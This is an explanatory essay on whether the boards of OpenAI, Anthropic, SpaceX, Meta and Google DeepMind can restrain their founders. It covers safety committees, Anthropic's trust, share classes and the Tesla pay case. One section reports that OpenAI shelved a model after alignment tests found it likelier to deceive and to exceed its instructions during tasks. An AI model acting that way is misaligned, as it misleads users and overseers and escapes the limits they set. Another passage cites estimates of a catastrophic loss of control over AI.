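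The break-in also exposed a problem that directors could have noticed without technical expertise. OpenAI was supposed to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but it hadn't updated the document since April 2025. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework didn't reflect the new corporate structure or the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it announced a rewrite in August 2026, when it already suspected that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. An attentive committee would probably have asked for the new rules earlier, though it's possible that the committee did ask and management was slow to act.

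### Did the committee stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model's results on alignment tests were poor. Compared with earlier models, it was likelier to deceive and to go beyond its instructions while pursuing a task.

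Jain is part of management, and it isn't clear what role, if any, the SSC played. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that OpenAI apparently made the decision alone and argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release over safety, but it is little help in judging whether the directors are independent. Managers might have made the same choice with a passive board. They might also have withdrawn the model because they expected the SSC to reject it, in which case the committee would have influenced the decision without any record of it.

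### Would these directors oppose Altman?

Kolter and Christiano make it slightly easier to dismiss Altman, though they can't do it by themselves. If the Group's board appoints the chief executive and both boards decide by a simple majority of all their directors, five of the eight outside directors on the Group's board would have to vote against Altman to dismiss him. The Foundation's board could instead replace his supporters on the Group's board with directors willing to dismiss him. That would take six votes, so if Kolter and Christiano were in favour, they would need only four of the same eight directors.

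Some of those eight have business reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI has profiled on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain considers a majority of the directors entangled with OpenAI's business, through companies they run or interests they hold in the industry. Many such ties would pass a stock exchange's independence test. Under the NYSE's rule, a bank with $20 billion in revenue could pay OpenAI up to $400 million a year without automatically disqualifying its chief executive as an independent director. A customer's chief executive can still be a good director, and might be the first to complain about an unreliable product. But customers usually want the newest model soon, which is the wrong incentive for a director deciding whether to delay it.

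Altman's investments are another test of the board. In 2023 the directors learned only by chance that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman held shares in Reddit and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. That is the normal way to handle a conflict of interest, and a clear improvement. But this process works only when directors know about the conflict, and they may find it harder to judge an investment that benefits from OpenAI's general strategy than one that benefits from a single contract. OpenAI has agreed to have conflict-of-interest policies but hasn't published the details. A stock-market listing would force it to reveal more, because American listed companies must report significant transactions in which their executives have a material interest.

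Christiano's appointment is probably the strongest evidence that the board has become more willing to hear dissent. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. This experience makes him much better able than most directors to notice when a reassuring test result reflects a weak test. The OpenAI Foundation says he has kept his government post but will recuse himself there from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

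Christiano also made his doubts public when he joined the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4 percent risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15 percent within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Directors who privately share his concern now know that at least one colleague does too, which should make it easier for them to speak up.

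Some people in AI safety worry that Christiano will become less candid about OpenAI now that he helps to oversee it. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one critic argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity. Christiano's statement is an early sign that he will remain candid, but deference usually develops over time. Even if he stays outspoken, he may not be able to win a majority on the SSC. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone, who joined the committee in 2024, all sit on both boards and could outvote him and Kolter if they are still committee members.

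Outsiders have few ways to check the board's independence. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't answer questions from the news organisation CalMatters about how it would protect the Foundation's independence. As of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the Group's three independent committees existed. The Group must publish a progress report on its mission at least once a year, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to include which directors OpenAI counts as independent and when the SSC had used its powers, but the agreement doesn't require either.

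The board's practical independence probably also depends on what it is deciding. Dismissing Altman could still set off the kind of revolt that defeated the directors in 2023, since employees can still leave after the restructuring. Delaying a model keeps Altman in his job and gives employees less reason to quit, and the SSC can do it in response to bad test results however highly it thinks of him. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee can delay a model when management is willing to wait, but it doesn't establish whether Altman had wanted to release either of the delayed models on schedule.

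## Does Anthropic's trust keep its board independent of its founders?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect four of the company's seven directors, and the founders can't vote those four out, so most of the board doesn't depend on the founders for its seats. But the founders elect the other three directors, and in some disputes Anthropic's employees decide who gets one of the trust's four seats. One of those four seats was also empty from May 2026 until at least late October, and during that time the directors the trust had elected made up only half the board.

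### Why did Anthropic create a trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary corporate governance works less well the more a company affects people who have no contract with it. The general public can't bargain for better terms the way customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic expected AI to affect the public more than almost any earlier technology, through national security risks, economic disruption and improvements in health.

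The PBC form lets directors consider those effects, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to people with no money in the company, so it created Class T stock, which has no claim on profits. Only the trust holds this stock, and it uses it to elect and remove directors. The trust is legally a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of particular people. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's: the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

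The idea first appeared in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents as a committee that would elect its first director in 2023. The trust that replaced it was to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic said it delayed the majority because young companies often work best with simple governance and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in what it called an experiment. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

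Anthropic didn't expect the trust to get involved in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It gave an example of what the trust could do, which was to make sure the company's leaders have good reason to test new models for catastrophic risks, even if that means a competitor gets to market first.

### Who are the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

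Only Shah, the chair, is still a trustee. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth position was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and must tell the board's nominating committee in advance. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit.

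The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, according to the company's announcement of Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026). A trustee who wants to slow down a profitable product therefore doesn't have to worry about their own shares losing value, unlike Ruth Adler, the imaginary director with $20 million of stock. The directors the trustees elect may still own shares, since companies often pay directors partly in stock.

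The trustees could still defer to the founders for reasons other than money. The founders were running Anthropic when its board picked the first five trustees, so they presumably had a large influence on the choice, and those five or people they chose have picked every later trustee. This is a weaker form of co-option than the one Coles and colleagues measured, because the chief executive has no vote on new trustees. The one-year terms could also discourage dissent, because a trustee who keeps making trouble for the company needs the other trustees to reappoint them every year.

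Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, has a different objection. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The change in membership partly supports him. Christiano is an AI safety researcher, and none of the four current trustees became known for work in that field. They may judge institutions better than Christiano did, but they are more likely to need someone else to explain a model's test results.

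### What do the five classes of stock control?

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It set out its new share structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
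| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined, so the founders decide those elections if they agree. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned Class A holders in the filing that they generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote". Each of the seven founders also owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time, which together made up roughly a tenth of the company.

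The listing increased the founders' influence over the board. Before it, holders of ordinary shares elected two directors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela. Holders of preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The general vote now fills all three seats, so investors no longer have a seat of their own, and Razavi will need the founders' support to keep hers. At most startups, founders lose seats to investors as the company raises money, but Anthropic's founders gained power over a third seat even though the company had raised more than almost any other in history.

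*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from two days before the listing, gives each class of shares the same rights as the earlier filing. The only related change is that Anthropic would authorise the Class E shares just before the offering closed instead of when it closed. Zinner's account of the final prospectus gives the same division of votes and board seats.

#### What if the founders disagree?

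Seven people own the Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, so any four can presumably cast all of the share's votes. If no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose three founders support one candidate, three support another and one won't choose. If Class A holders split 60–40, the Class F vote does too, and public investors may decide the election. The founders' own Class A shares would then matter more than usual. So would the shares of two charities, which Dario Amodei votes on their behalf, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

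The seven don't include everyone Anthropic calls a founder. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann has no part in the voting company, although Anthropic told the publication it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

#### When does the founders' control end?

The Class F share disappears if the Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, the share keeps 50.1 percent of the general vote even if the company issues new stock or the founders give away most of their shares, as they have pledged. If only three founders remained in the LLC, two would be a majority, so two people could control that 50.1 percent while owning very little of the company.

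Ten years after the listing, the founders may also choose to give up their control, according to ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. Bebchuk and Kastiel would let shareholders without ties to the founders decide instead.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three directors, and the trust will still elect the majority. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. American companies once used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, but most large ones have since abandoned them. The trust's power has no expiry date. According to ifeng, it ends only if 85 percent of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or if the trust gives it up with the board's approval.

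### Could the board dismiss Dario Amodei?

In October 2026, before the listing, the trust had elected three of the six sitting directors. They were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three were the Amodeis and Razavi. The trust also had the right to fill a seventh seat, which had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, resigned in May.

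Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The table shows what would happen if the directors elected by the trust always voted together and the other three always voted against them.

| Motion | With the seat empty | With the seat filled by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive, proposed by the trust's directors | Fails, 3–3 | Passes, 4–3 |
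| Approve a deal that management wants and the trust's directors oppose | Tied 3–3, then passes on the chief executive's casting vote | Fails, 3–4 |

The casting vote makes no difference to a dismissal. Amodei couldn't use it because of his conflict of interest, but three votes out of six still wouldn't be enough to dismiss him. Delaware's default rule requires support from a majority of the directors present, so he could defeat a motion with three supporters by staying in the meeting and abstaining. If he left, three votes out of five would be enough, unless Anthropic's own rules required more.

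The casting vote could matter a great deal on other questions. With a majority of the seats, the trust's directors should be able to block a dangerous deal. But with one of those seats empty, the board could split evenly, and the chief executive could break the tie in favor of the deal. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

It isn't clear whether the trust filled the seat before the listing or whether the new charter kept the casting vote. Neither matters much if the trust has four directors who vote together, because four votes are a majority on a board of seven, which can't tie when everyone votes. But if one of the four trusted Amodei more than the other three did and voted no, the motion would fail 3–4 unless Razavi or one of the Amodeis supported it.

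Dismissing Amodei as chief executive also wouldn't remove him from the board. He holds his seat through the general vote, so if the other founders stood by him, he could stay on as a director and argue for his reinstatement. OpenAI's directors had the power to remove Greg Brockman from their board, but the trust's directors at Anthropic probably couldn't remove either of the Amodeis.

They would also need the company to keep running. Amazon owns about 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent. Their Class N shares carry no general votes, but both companies also supply Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and its suppliers' contracts set conditions on some of its financing. Zinner notes that these contractual rights don't show that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. But Microsoft had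 no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, and its offer to hire OpenAI's staff did more than any vote to bring Altman back.

### What if the trust and the founders disagree about a director?

The trust can normally replace the directors it elects. If one of its four refused to vote against Amodei, the trustees could look for someone who would. But one of the four is a "designated" director. When the trust chooses that director, or tries to remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

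This rule could decide who controls the company. The founders elect three directors and the trust freely elects three, so if the two sides were completely opposed, the designated director would have the deciding vote. The trust might want to replace a designated director who supports Amodei. If the committee objects and the employees side with it, that director stays and Amodei keeps his job by 4–3. If the designated seat is empty and the employees reject the trust's candidate, the seat presumably stays empty, and Amodei also keeps his job in a 3–3 tie.

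Mowshowitz similarly concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. But they would also need the nominating committee, which isn't made up only of founders. And the employees' power covers only one seat, so they can't take away the other three.

Anthropic's employees can influence this decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign in 2023. That could help either side. Employees who thought the founders had abandoned the company's mission could vote for the trust's candidate and keep their jobs. But most employees know the founders far better than they know four part-time trustees, and many would worry about what a fight over the chief executive would do to the value of their shares. If most of them sided with the chief executive, as OpenAI's employees did, the trust would lose.

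In September 2026, before filing its prospectus, Anthropic was considering a special class of stock that would let employees break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The Class E shares exclude the co-founders, who could otherwise vote on both sides of a dispute.

### How close are the founders to the board's work?

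Daniela Amodei chairs the board, which is supposed to supervise her brother, the chief executive. She is also the company's president. Stock exchange rules would not count her as an independent director.

She also sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq allows this because Anthropic counts as a controlled company, which Reuters attributes to the trust's power to elect most of the board. So the power that is meant to keep the board independent of the founders also allows a founder to join the committee that can challenge the trust's choice of a director. The committee also hears in advance whom the trustees have chosen as new trustees. It can't reject them, but the notice gives management a chance to object privately.

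Hastings could still act as a check on the founders. He is the lead independent director, a role that usually includes running meetings of the independent directors without management. He has been a demanding executive and is rich enough not to need the job. But he was also one of the two directors in the Facebook "founder bias" case. Believing that founders usually know best doesn't mean he would defer to one who seemed reckless. Even so, the trust chose a founder with long experience of how founders see their boards, rather than someone known for opposing founders.

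The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, and neither works for Anthropic. Narasimhan runs a company that has to prove its drugs are safe enough to sell, which is useful experience for deciding whether to release a model. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they will rely more on Anthropic's staff for technical explanations than Zico Kolter or Christiano relies on OpenAI's. The committee may also lack the power to halt a release by itself, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

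### What can the trust find out, and what can it block?

Anthropic has to tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. According to loops, under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice at least gives trustees time to ask questions about a planned transfer, which OpenAI's directors didn't have before ChatGPT's launch.

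But advance notice doesn't give the trust a veto. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust can block important decisions. Loops thinks the trust would do so through its directors, which fits how Anthropic described the trust in 2023. It would have to persuade four directors to vote against the action, or replace those who wouldn't, before management went ahead. This might work well for a share sale that takes months, but the trustees would probably be too late to stop a model release planned for a few days away, even if the company had to tell them about it.

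Outsiders had difficulty judging any of this until October 2026 because Anthropic hadn't published the trust's terms. In 2023 the company said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, looked for the answer in an earlier version of the charter. The writer interpreted the charter to mean that the trust's shares would last forever unless the trust itself decided otherwise, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's announcement. Loops later reached a similar interpretation and inferred that the shareholders' power must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

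The Wall Street Journal still called the trust opaque four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. The prospectus disclosed how trustees get their positions, how the employees' vote works, when the founders' control ends and how many shareholders it would take to end the trust's control. Loops had also asked for the full trust agreement and a separate Voting Agreement, which might have required the trust to choose directors in a particular way. It is less clear whether the Voting Agreement ever limited the trust's choices.

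An 85 percent threshold protects the trust well. Holders of just over 15 percent of the voting shares could block its abolition by voting no or not voting, and many small investors never vote. Amazon and Google would normally have no say, because their shares don't carry votes. Investors who disliked the trust would have a better chance of persuading the founders to use the employees' vote than of abolishing the trust.

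### Has the trust ever overruled management?

Stokel-Walker asks who at Anthropic could say no when its mission and its financial interests conflict. Four directors have the formal power to do so, but there is no publicly known case in which the trust, or the directors it elected, overruled management.

This is weak evidence that the trust defers to the founders. Anthropic expected the trust to act only on rare, extreme questions, and it may not have faced one yet. The founders set up the trust and may agree with it about most things. Trustees who did object to something would probably raise it privately first, and if the company then changed its plans, it would have no reason to announce the change. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models, but outsiders know this mainly because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit, and nobody has questioned Anthropic's trustees under oath.

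Critics also disagree about whether more powerful founders would be bad. Anthropic says in its filing that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their votes protect the company from investors who want faster profits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that this could protect long-term research. But the same votes concentrate power over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a small group whose views on safety and acceptable use might prevail for years. If the founders are wrong about either, public investors can't correct them, so the trust must.

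The pressure on the trust will probably grow now that Anthropic is a listed company. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026), and the share price will move every time the company delays a product. The trustees don't lose money when the price falls, but the employees who might have to vote on the designated director do.

The vacancy on the board is slightly better evidence about the trustees than the lack of a public dispute. For about five months they had the right to appoint a majority and didn't use it. Finding a good director can easily take that long, particularly one with no ties to a competitor, and the trustees may not have expected a disagreement that would make it urgent. But while there was no fourth director, the charter at the time let Dario Amodei break a tie in management's favour, so trustees who were worried about the founders would have had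 good reason to hurry.

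## What can directors do when the founder or a parent company holds the votes?

Directors can refuse a founder who controls the votes, but the founder can usually replace them. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit exist partly to prevent this. SpaceX and Meta have no such body, and at Google DeepMind the founder answers to a parent company. The table shows who could dismiss each chief executive in late 2026.

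| Company | Chief executive | Who can dismiss them | Who could reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Holders of a majority of Class B votes, of which Musk has about 92% | Musk would have to agree to it in the first place |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A majority of the board | Zuckerberg, whose 61% of the votes can replace the board |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Google's management | Alphabet's board, which Google's two founders can replace |

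Directors can still put some pressure on a founder by refusing to approve a deal. A founder can't complete a merger or issue new shares without the board's approval, and replacing the directors who refuse makes the quarrel public and may bring lawsuits. Suppose a founder wants the company to buy another business he owns, and removes a director the day before she would have voted against it. Other shareholders will ask why, and a judge might too. Directors therefore have some bargaining power over deals that benefit the founder personally. They have much less over a decision such as releasing an AI model, which management can usually make without them.

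### Why can't SpaceX's board dismiss Musk?

Elon Musk merged his AI company xAI into SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares in June. According to its prospectus, each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten, which gives Musk about 82 percent of all votes. Class B holders also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which meant five of the eight at the time of the listing. All shareholders vote on the other three, but Musk has a majority there too. He can remove any director in writing, without giving a reason or calling a meeting.

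Only a majority vote of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director. According to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Lucian Bebchuk called this clause uncommon because founders with voting control normally leave dismissal to the board and rely on their power to replace the board. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which investors point out that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

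Musk could keep this protection while selling most of his stake. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, so he needs only slightly more than that, or about 3.6 percent of the company, to have a majority of the class. Class B shares normally become Class A shares when sold, so selling down to that level would reduce his share of the general vote to about 22 percent. But he would still elect most of the directors and decide whether he could be dismissed. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to this arrangement before the listing, because Class B holders keep the right to elect most of the board as long as one Class B share exists (CII (2026)).

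Musk can also vote shares he hasn't earned yet. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion restricted Class B shares, which he will keep only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. Those shares alone outnumber the Class B shares that everyone else holds.

When SpaceX listed, its board classified five of its eight directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules. That gave it a formally independent majority, which a controlled company doesn't need. But most of the five had long histories with Musk. Luke Nosek co-founded PayPal with him. Ira Ehrenpreis sits on Tesla's board, and Steve Jurvetson did until 2020. Randy Glein had attended SpaceX's board meetings as an observer since 2009. The fifth, Donald Harrison, probably depends least on Musk, because he is a senior executive at Google, which competes with SpaceX in AI.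 The other three directors included Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, whose base salary Musk has historically set.

The board is "stacked with Musk empire loyalists", according to the headline of Stockopedia's *Factbox*. Directors who have invested with Musk for fifteen years may also be unusually good at telling when one of his plans is going wrong. But if they can't persuade him, he can remove them from the board.

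### How much does Zuckerberg's control of Meta differ?

Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg by an ordinary vote. Zuckerberg, who also chairs the board, could then use his own votes to replace them with directors who would reinstate him. He might even replace them before they could dismiss him, if he heard what they were planning. The result would probably be the same as at SpaceX, but Meta's board could at least force Zuckerberg to overrule it in public.

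Meta's Class B shares also carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg owns about 90 percent of them, according to Open MIC. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his share of the total vote at more than 61 percent. The proposal it describes asked Meta's board to phase out the extra votes, within seven years if possible. A similar proposal was on the ballot at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, where shareholders rejected the outside proposals, according to Barchart (2026).

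This doesn't show that most investors were happy with Zuckerberg's control. Meta (2026) reported that holders of 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in the meeting. At ten votes each, the Class B shares had 66 percent of the votes present. A proposal supported by every Class A holder and opposed by every Class B holder would have received only 34 percent. One that received 28 percent with no Class B support would have won the votes of more than four-fifths of the Class A shares.

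The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) therefore asked shareholders to support a proposal that Meta report votes separately for each class of shares. The separate results would have let a director who wanted to challenge Zuckerberg show how many other shareholders agreed, though they wouldn't have reduced his power.

### Why did DeepMind fail to get independence from Google?

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and is its CEO, but he doesn't control its votes. He sold the company to Google in 2014, and Google's parent, Alphabet, owns all of it. A board inside DeepMind could therefore protect or restrain him only as far as Alphabet allowed. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a narrow majority of Alphabet's votes.

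DeepMind's founders had worried about this from the start. They reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, but Google never disclosed who was on it. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One idea was a nonprofit-like legal structure, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. Hassabis told employees that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

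People familiar with the talks told the newspaper that the plan made little financial sense for Alphabet, which had bought DeepMind and paid for its research for years. The founders also had little bargaining power because they had already sold the votes. They could have threatened to leave, but Google would have kept the technology, the computers and anyone who stayed. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, wrote their protections into their structures while their founders still had control. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which gave Hassabis a larger organisation to run but one that would be harder to separate from Google.

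Google can dismiss Hassabis if he becomes reckless, and it knows far more about his work than a part-time director would. But Google could also overrule him for being too careful. If he wanted to delay a model that Google needed for its products, its power to dismiss him would make the delay less likely.

### What did a court find about Tesla's board?

A shareholder can ask a court to examine a deal between a company and a powerful founder. The best-known recent example is *Tornetta v. Musk*, about the $56 billion pay award that Tesla's board gave Musk in 2018. The award offered him options to buy twelve blocks of stock, each about 1 percent of the company. He would earn a block each time Tesla's market value rose by another $50 billion and the company met an operating target. Richard Tornetta, who sued on Tesla's behalf, owned nine shares, according to Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court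 reverses Chancery Court's Tesla decision* (2025).

In her 2024 decision after the trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick looked closely at who had bargained with Musk. Ehrenpreis, who led the board's pay committee, had known him for about fifteen years. Antonio Gracias, another committee member, had done business with Musk for even longer and went on holiday with his family. Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, handled much of the communication between the two sides and had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

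Musk proposed the outline of the award and largely controlled the timetable. The committee didn't compare the award with what similar companies paid, as boards normally do, and showed little sign of bargaining hard. Musk testified that he was, in effect, negotiating against himself when he changed the terms late in the process. McCormick concluded that Musk's status had created a "distortion field" that kept the board from negotiating at arm's length, as Katten recounts.

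The directors may have believed that Tesla couldn't do without Musk. In Hermalin's model, a board that rates its chief executive so highly has good reason to make concessions. But McCormick asked whether Tesla needed this award to keep Musk, and found that the board had never seriously considered the question. Musk hadn't threatened to leave, and he already owned about 22 percent of the company, so a $50 billion rise in its value would make him $11 billion richer without any award.

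McCormick found that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of the award, so he and the directors had to prove that it was fair. A vote of properly informed shareholders could have shifted that burden to Tornetta. The other shareholders had approved the award in 2018, but Tesla had described the committee members as independent and hadn't fully disclosed their ties to Musk or his part in designing the award. McCormick therefore gave the vote little weight and cancelled the award. Tesla sent shareholders her decision and held a second vote in June 2024. The holders of most of the disinterested shares again supported Musk, but McCormick ruled that approval after a trial came too late.

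Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. Cancelling it required putting both sides back where they had started, and this was impossible because Musk had already done the work. The court also held that McCormick had been wrong to make the defendants propose an alternative to full cancellation, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025). Tesla's side had to pay $1 in damages. The justices had "varying views" on whether the defendants had done anything wrong, as O'Connell (2025) reports, and they left the question open. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) describes this as the narrowest of three ways to decide the appeal. (The firm later advised SpaceX on its listing.)

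McCormick's account of how Tesla's directors deferred to Musk remains the most detailed a court has produced, but the higher court neither endorsed nor rejected her conclusions. The case didn't stop the two main negotiators, Ehrenpreis and Gracias, from working with Musk again. Both now sit on SpaceX's committee on pay and nominations, which Ehrenpreis chairs. SpaceX doesn't count Gracias as independent, but it can put him on the committee because it is a controlled company.

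### How have Delaware and other states changed the rules?

McCormick's decision angered many executives and encouraged companies to leave Delaware, a movement that lawyers call "DExit" (Sherman and Neely, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk's 2018 Equity Award*). Tesla and SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024. Delaware, which funds a large part of its budget with company fees, changed its law in March 2025.

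Before the change, a controlling shareholder who wanted judges to defer to a deal with the company generally needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Either approval is now enough, unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders. The committee needs at least two directors, each of whom the board must have found disinterested. The shareholders' vote must still be informed and uncoerced. Supporters say the new rules make it easier to predict whether a deal will survive in court, while critics say they let a controller choose the easier form of approval. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the main provisions in February 2026.

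Under the new law, Tornetta would probably have had a much harder case. Musk's 22 percent was well below the new one-third threshold for control, and the new presumption in favour of directors who meet the exchange's criteria could have covered Ehrenpreis and Gracias. Evidence of holidays and shared investments might have overcome that presumption, but Tornetta would have needed much of that evidence before he could question anyone under oath.

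Texas law protects directors further by requiring a shareholder who sues a director of a listed company to prove both a breach of duty and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX's bylaws also require shareholders to hold 3 percent of the company to sue on its behalf. That is about 395 million shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. National Law Review (2026) lists this threshold among the causes of a backlash against SpaceX's governance soon after the listing. Smaller investors can combine their shares, but of the holders listed in SpaceX's prospectus, only Musk and the funds connected to Gracias could meet the threshold alone.

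SpaceX's shareholders also give up jury trials and can't bring class actions unless the company agrees. Cases that the Texas Business Court can't hear may go to arbitration. Nevada, where Musk's companies have also used corporate entities, is similarly protective of controllers. In its analysis of the xAI merger, in which Musk controlled both companies, The D&O Diary (2026) notes that routing important approvals through Nevada before a stock-market listing can reduce a controller's legal risk.

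A possible merger between SpaceX and Tesla will test what directors can still do. Both companies formed special committees in October 2026, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. SpaceX's committee members are Glein and Roelof Botha, and Tesla's are Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung (TMTPost's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判*). Botha, the former head of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, joined SpaceX's board days after the listing and has known Musk since they worked together at PayPal, according to Fortune (2026).

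A committee can hire its own advisers, demand a different price or refuse the deal. In Delaware, a controller who ignores it may have to prove in court that the deal was fair. Texas law weakens that threat, so SpaceX's committee probably has less bargaining power. Tesla's shareholders have more, because Musk doesn't have a majority there. According to *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026), the two companies could agree to merge by the end of 2026, and Tesla would need the support of half of all its shares. Investors who don't vote would therefore count against the deal.

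### Is it better when everyone knows the founder is in charge?

One advantage of open founder control over a more complicated structure is that outsiders know who is in charge. Anyone who bought SpaceX shares could read beforehand that Musk would control the company, and could refuse to buy or offer less. Tian (2026) notes in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* that investors who accept such terms sometimes do well, as Warren Buffett's did, and sometimes don't. If Grok, SpaceX's AI model, causes serious harm, nobody will have to work out whether a trustee, a nonprofit director or a safety committee could have prevented it. At OpenAI, outsiders still can't tell which decisions the directors made and which they only accepted. Regulators may also intervene less than they should when a structure looks independent but isn't.

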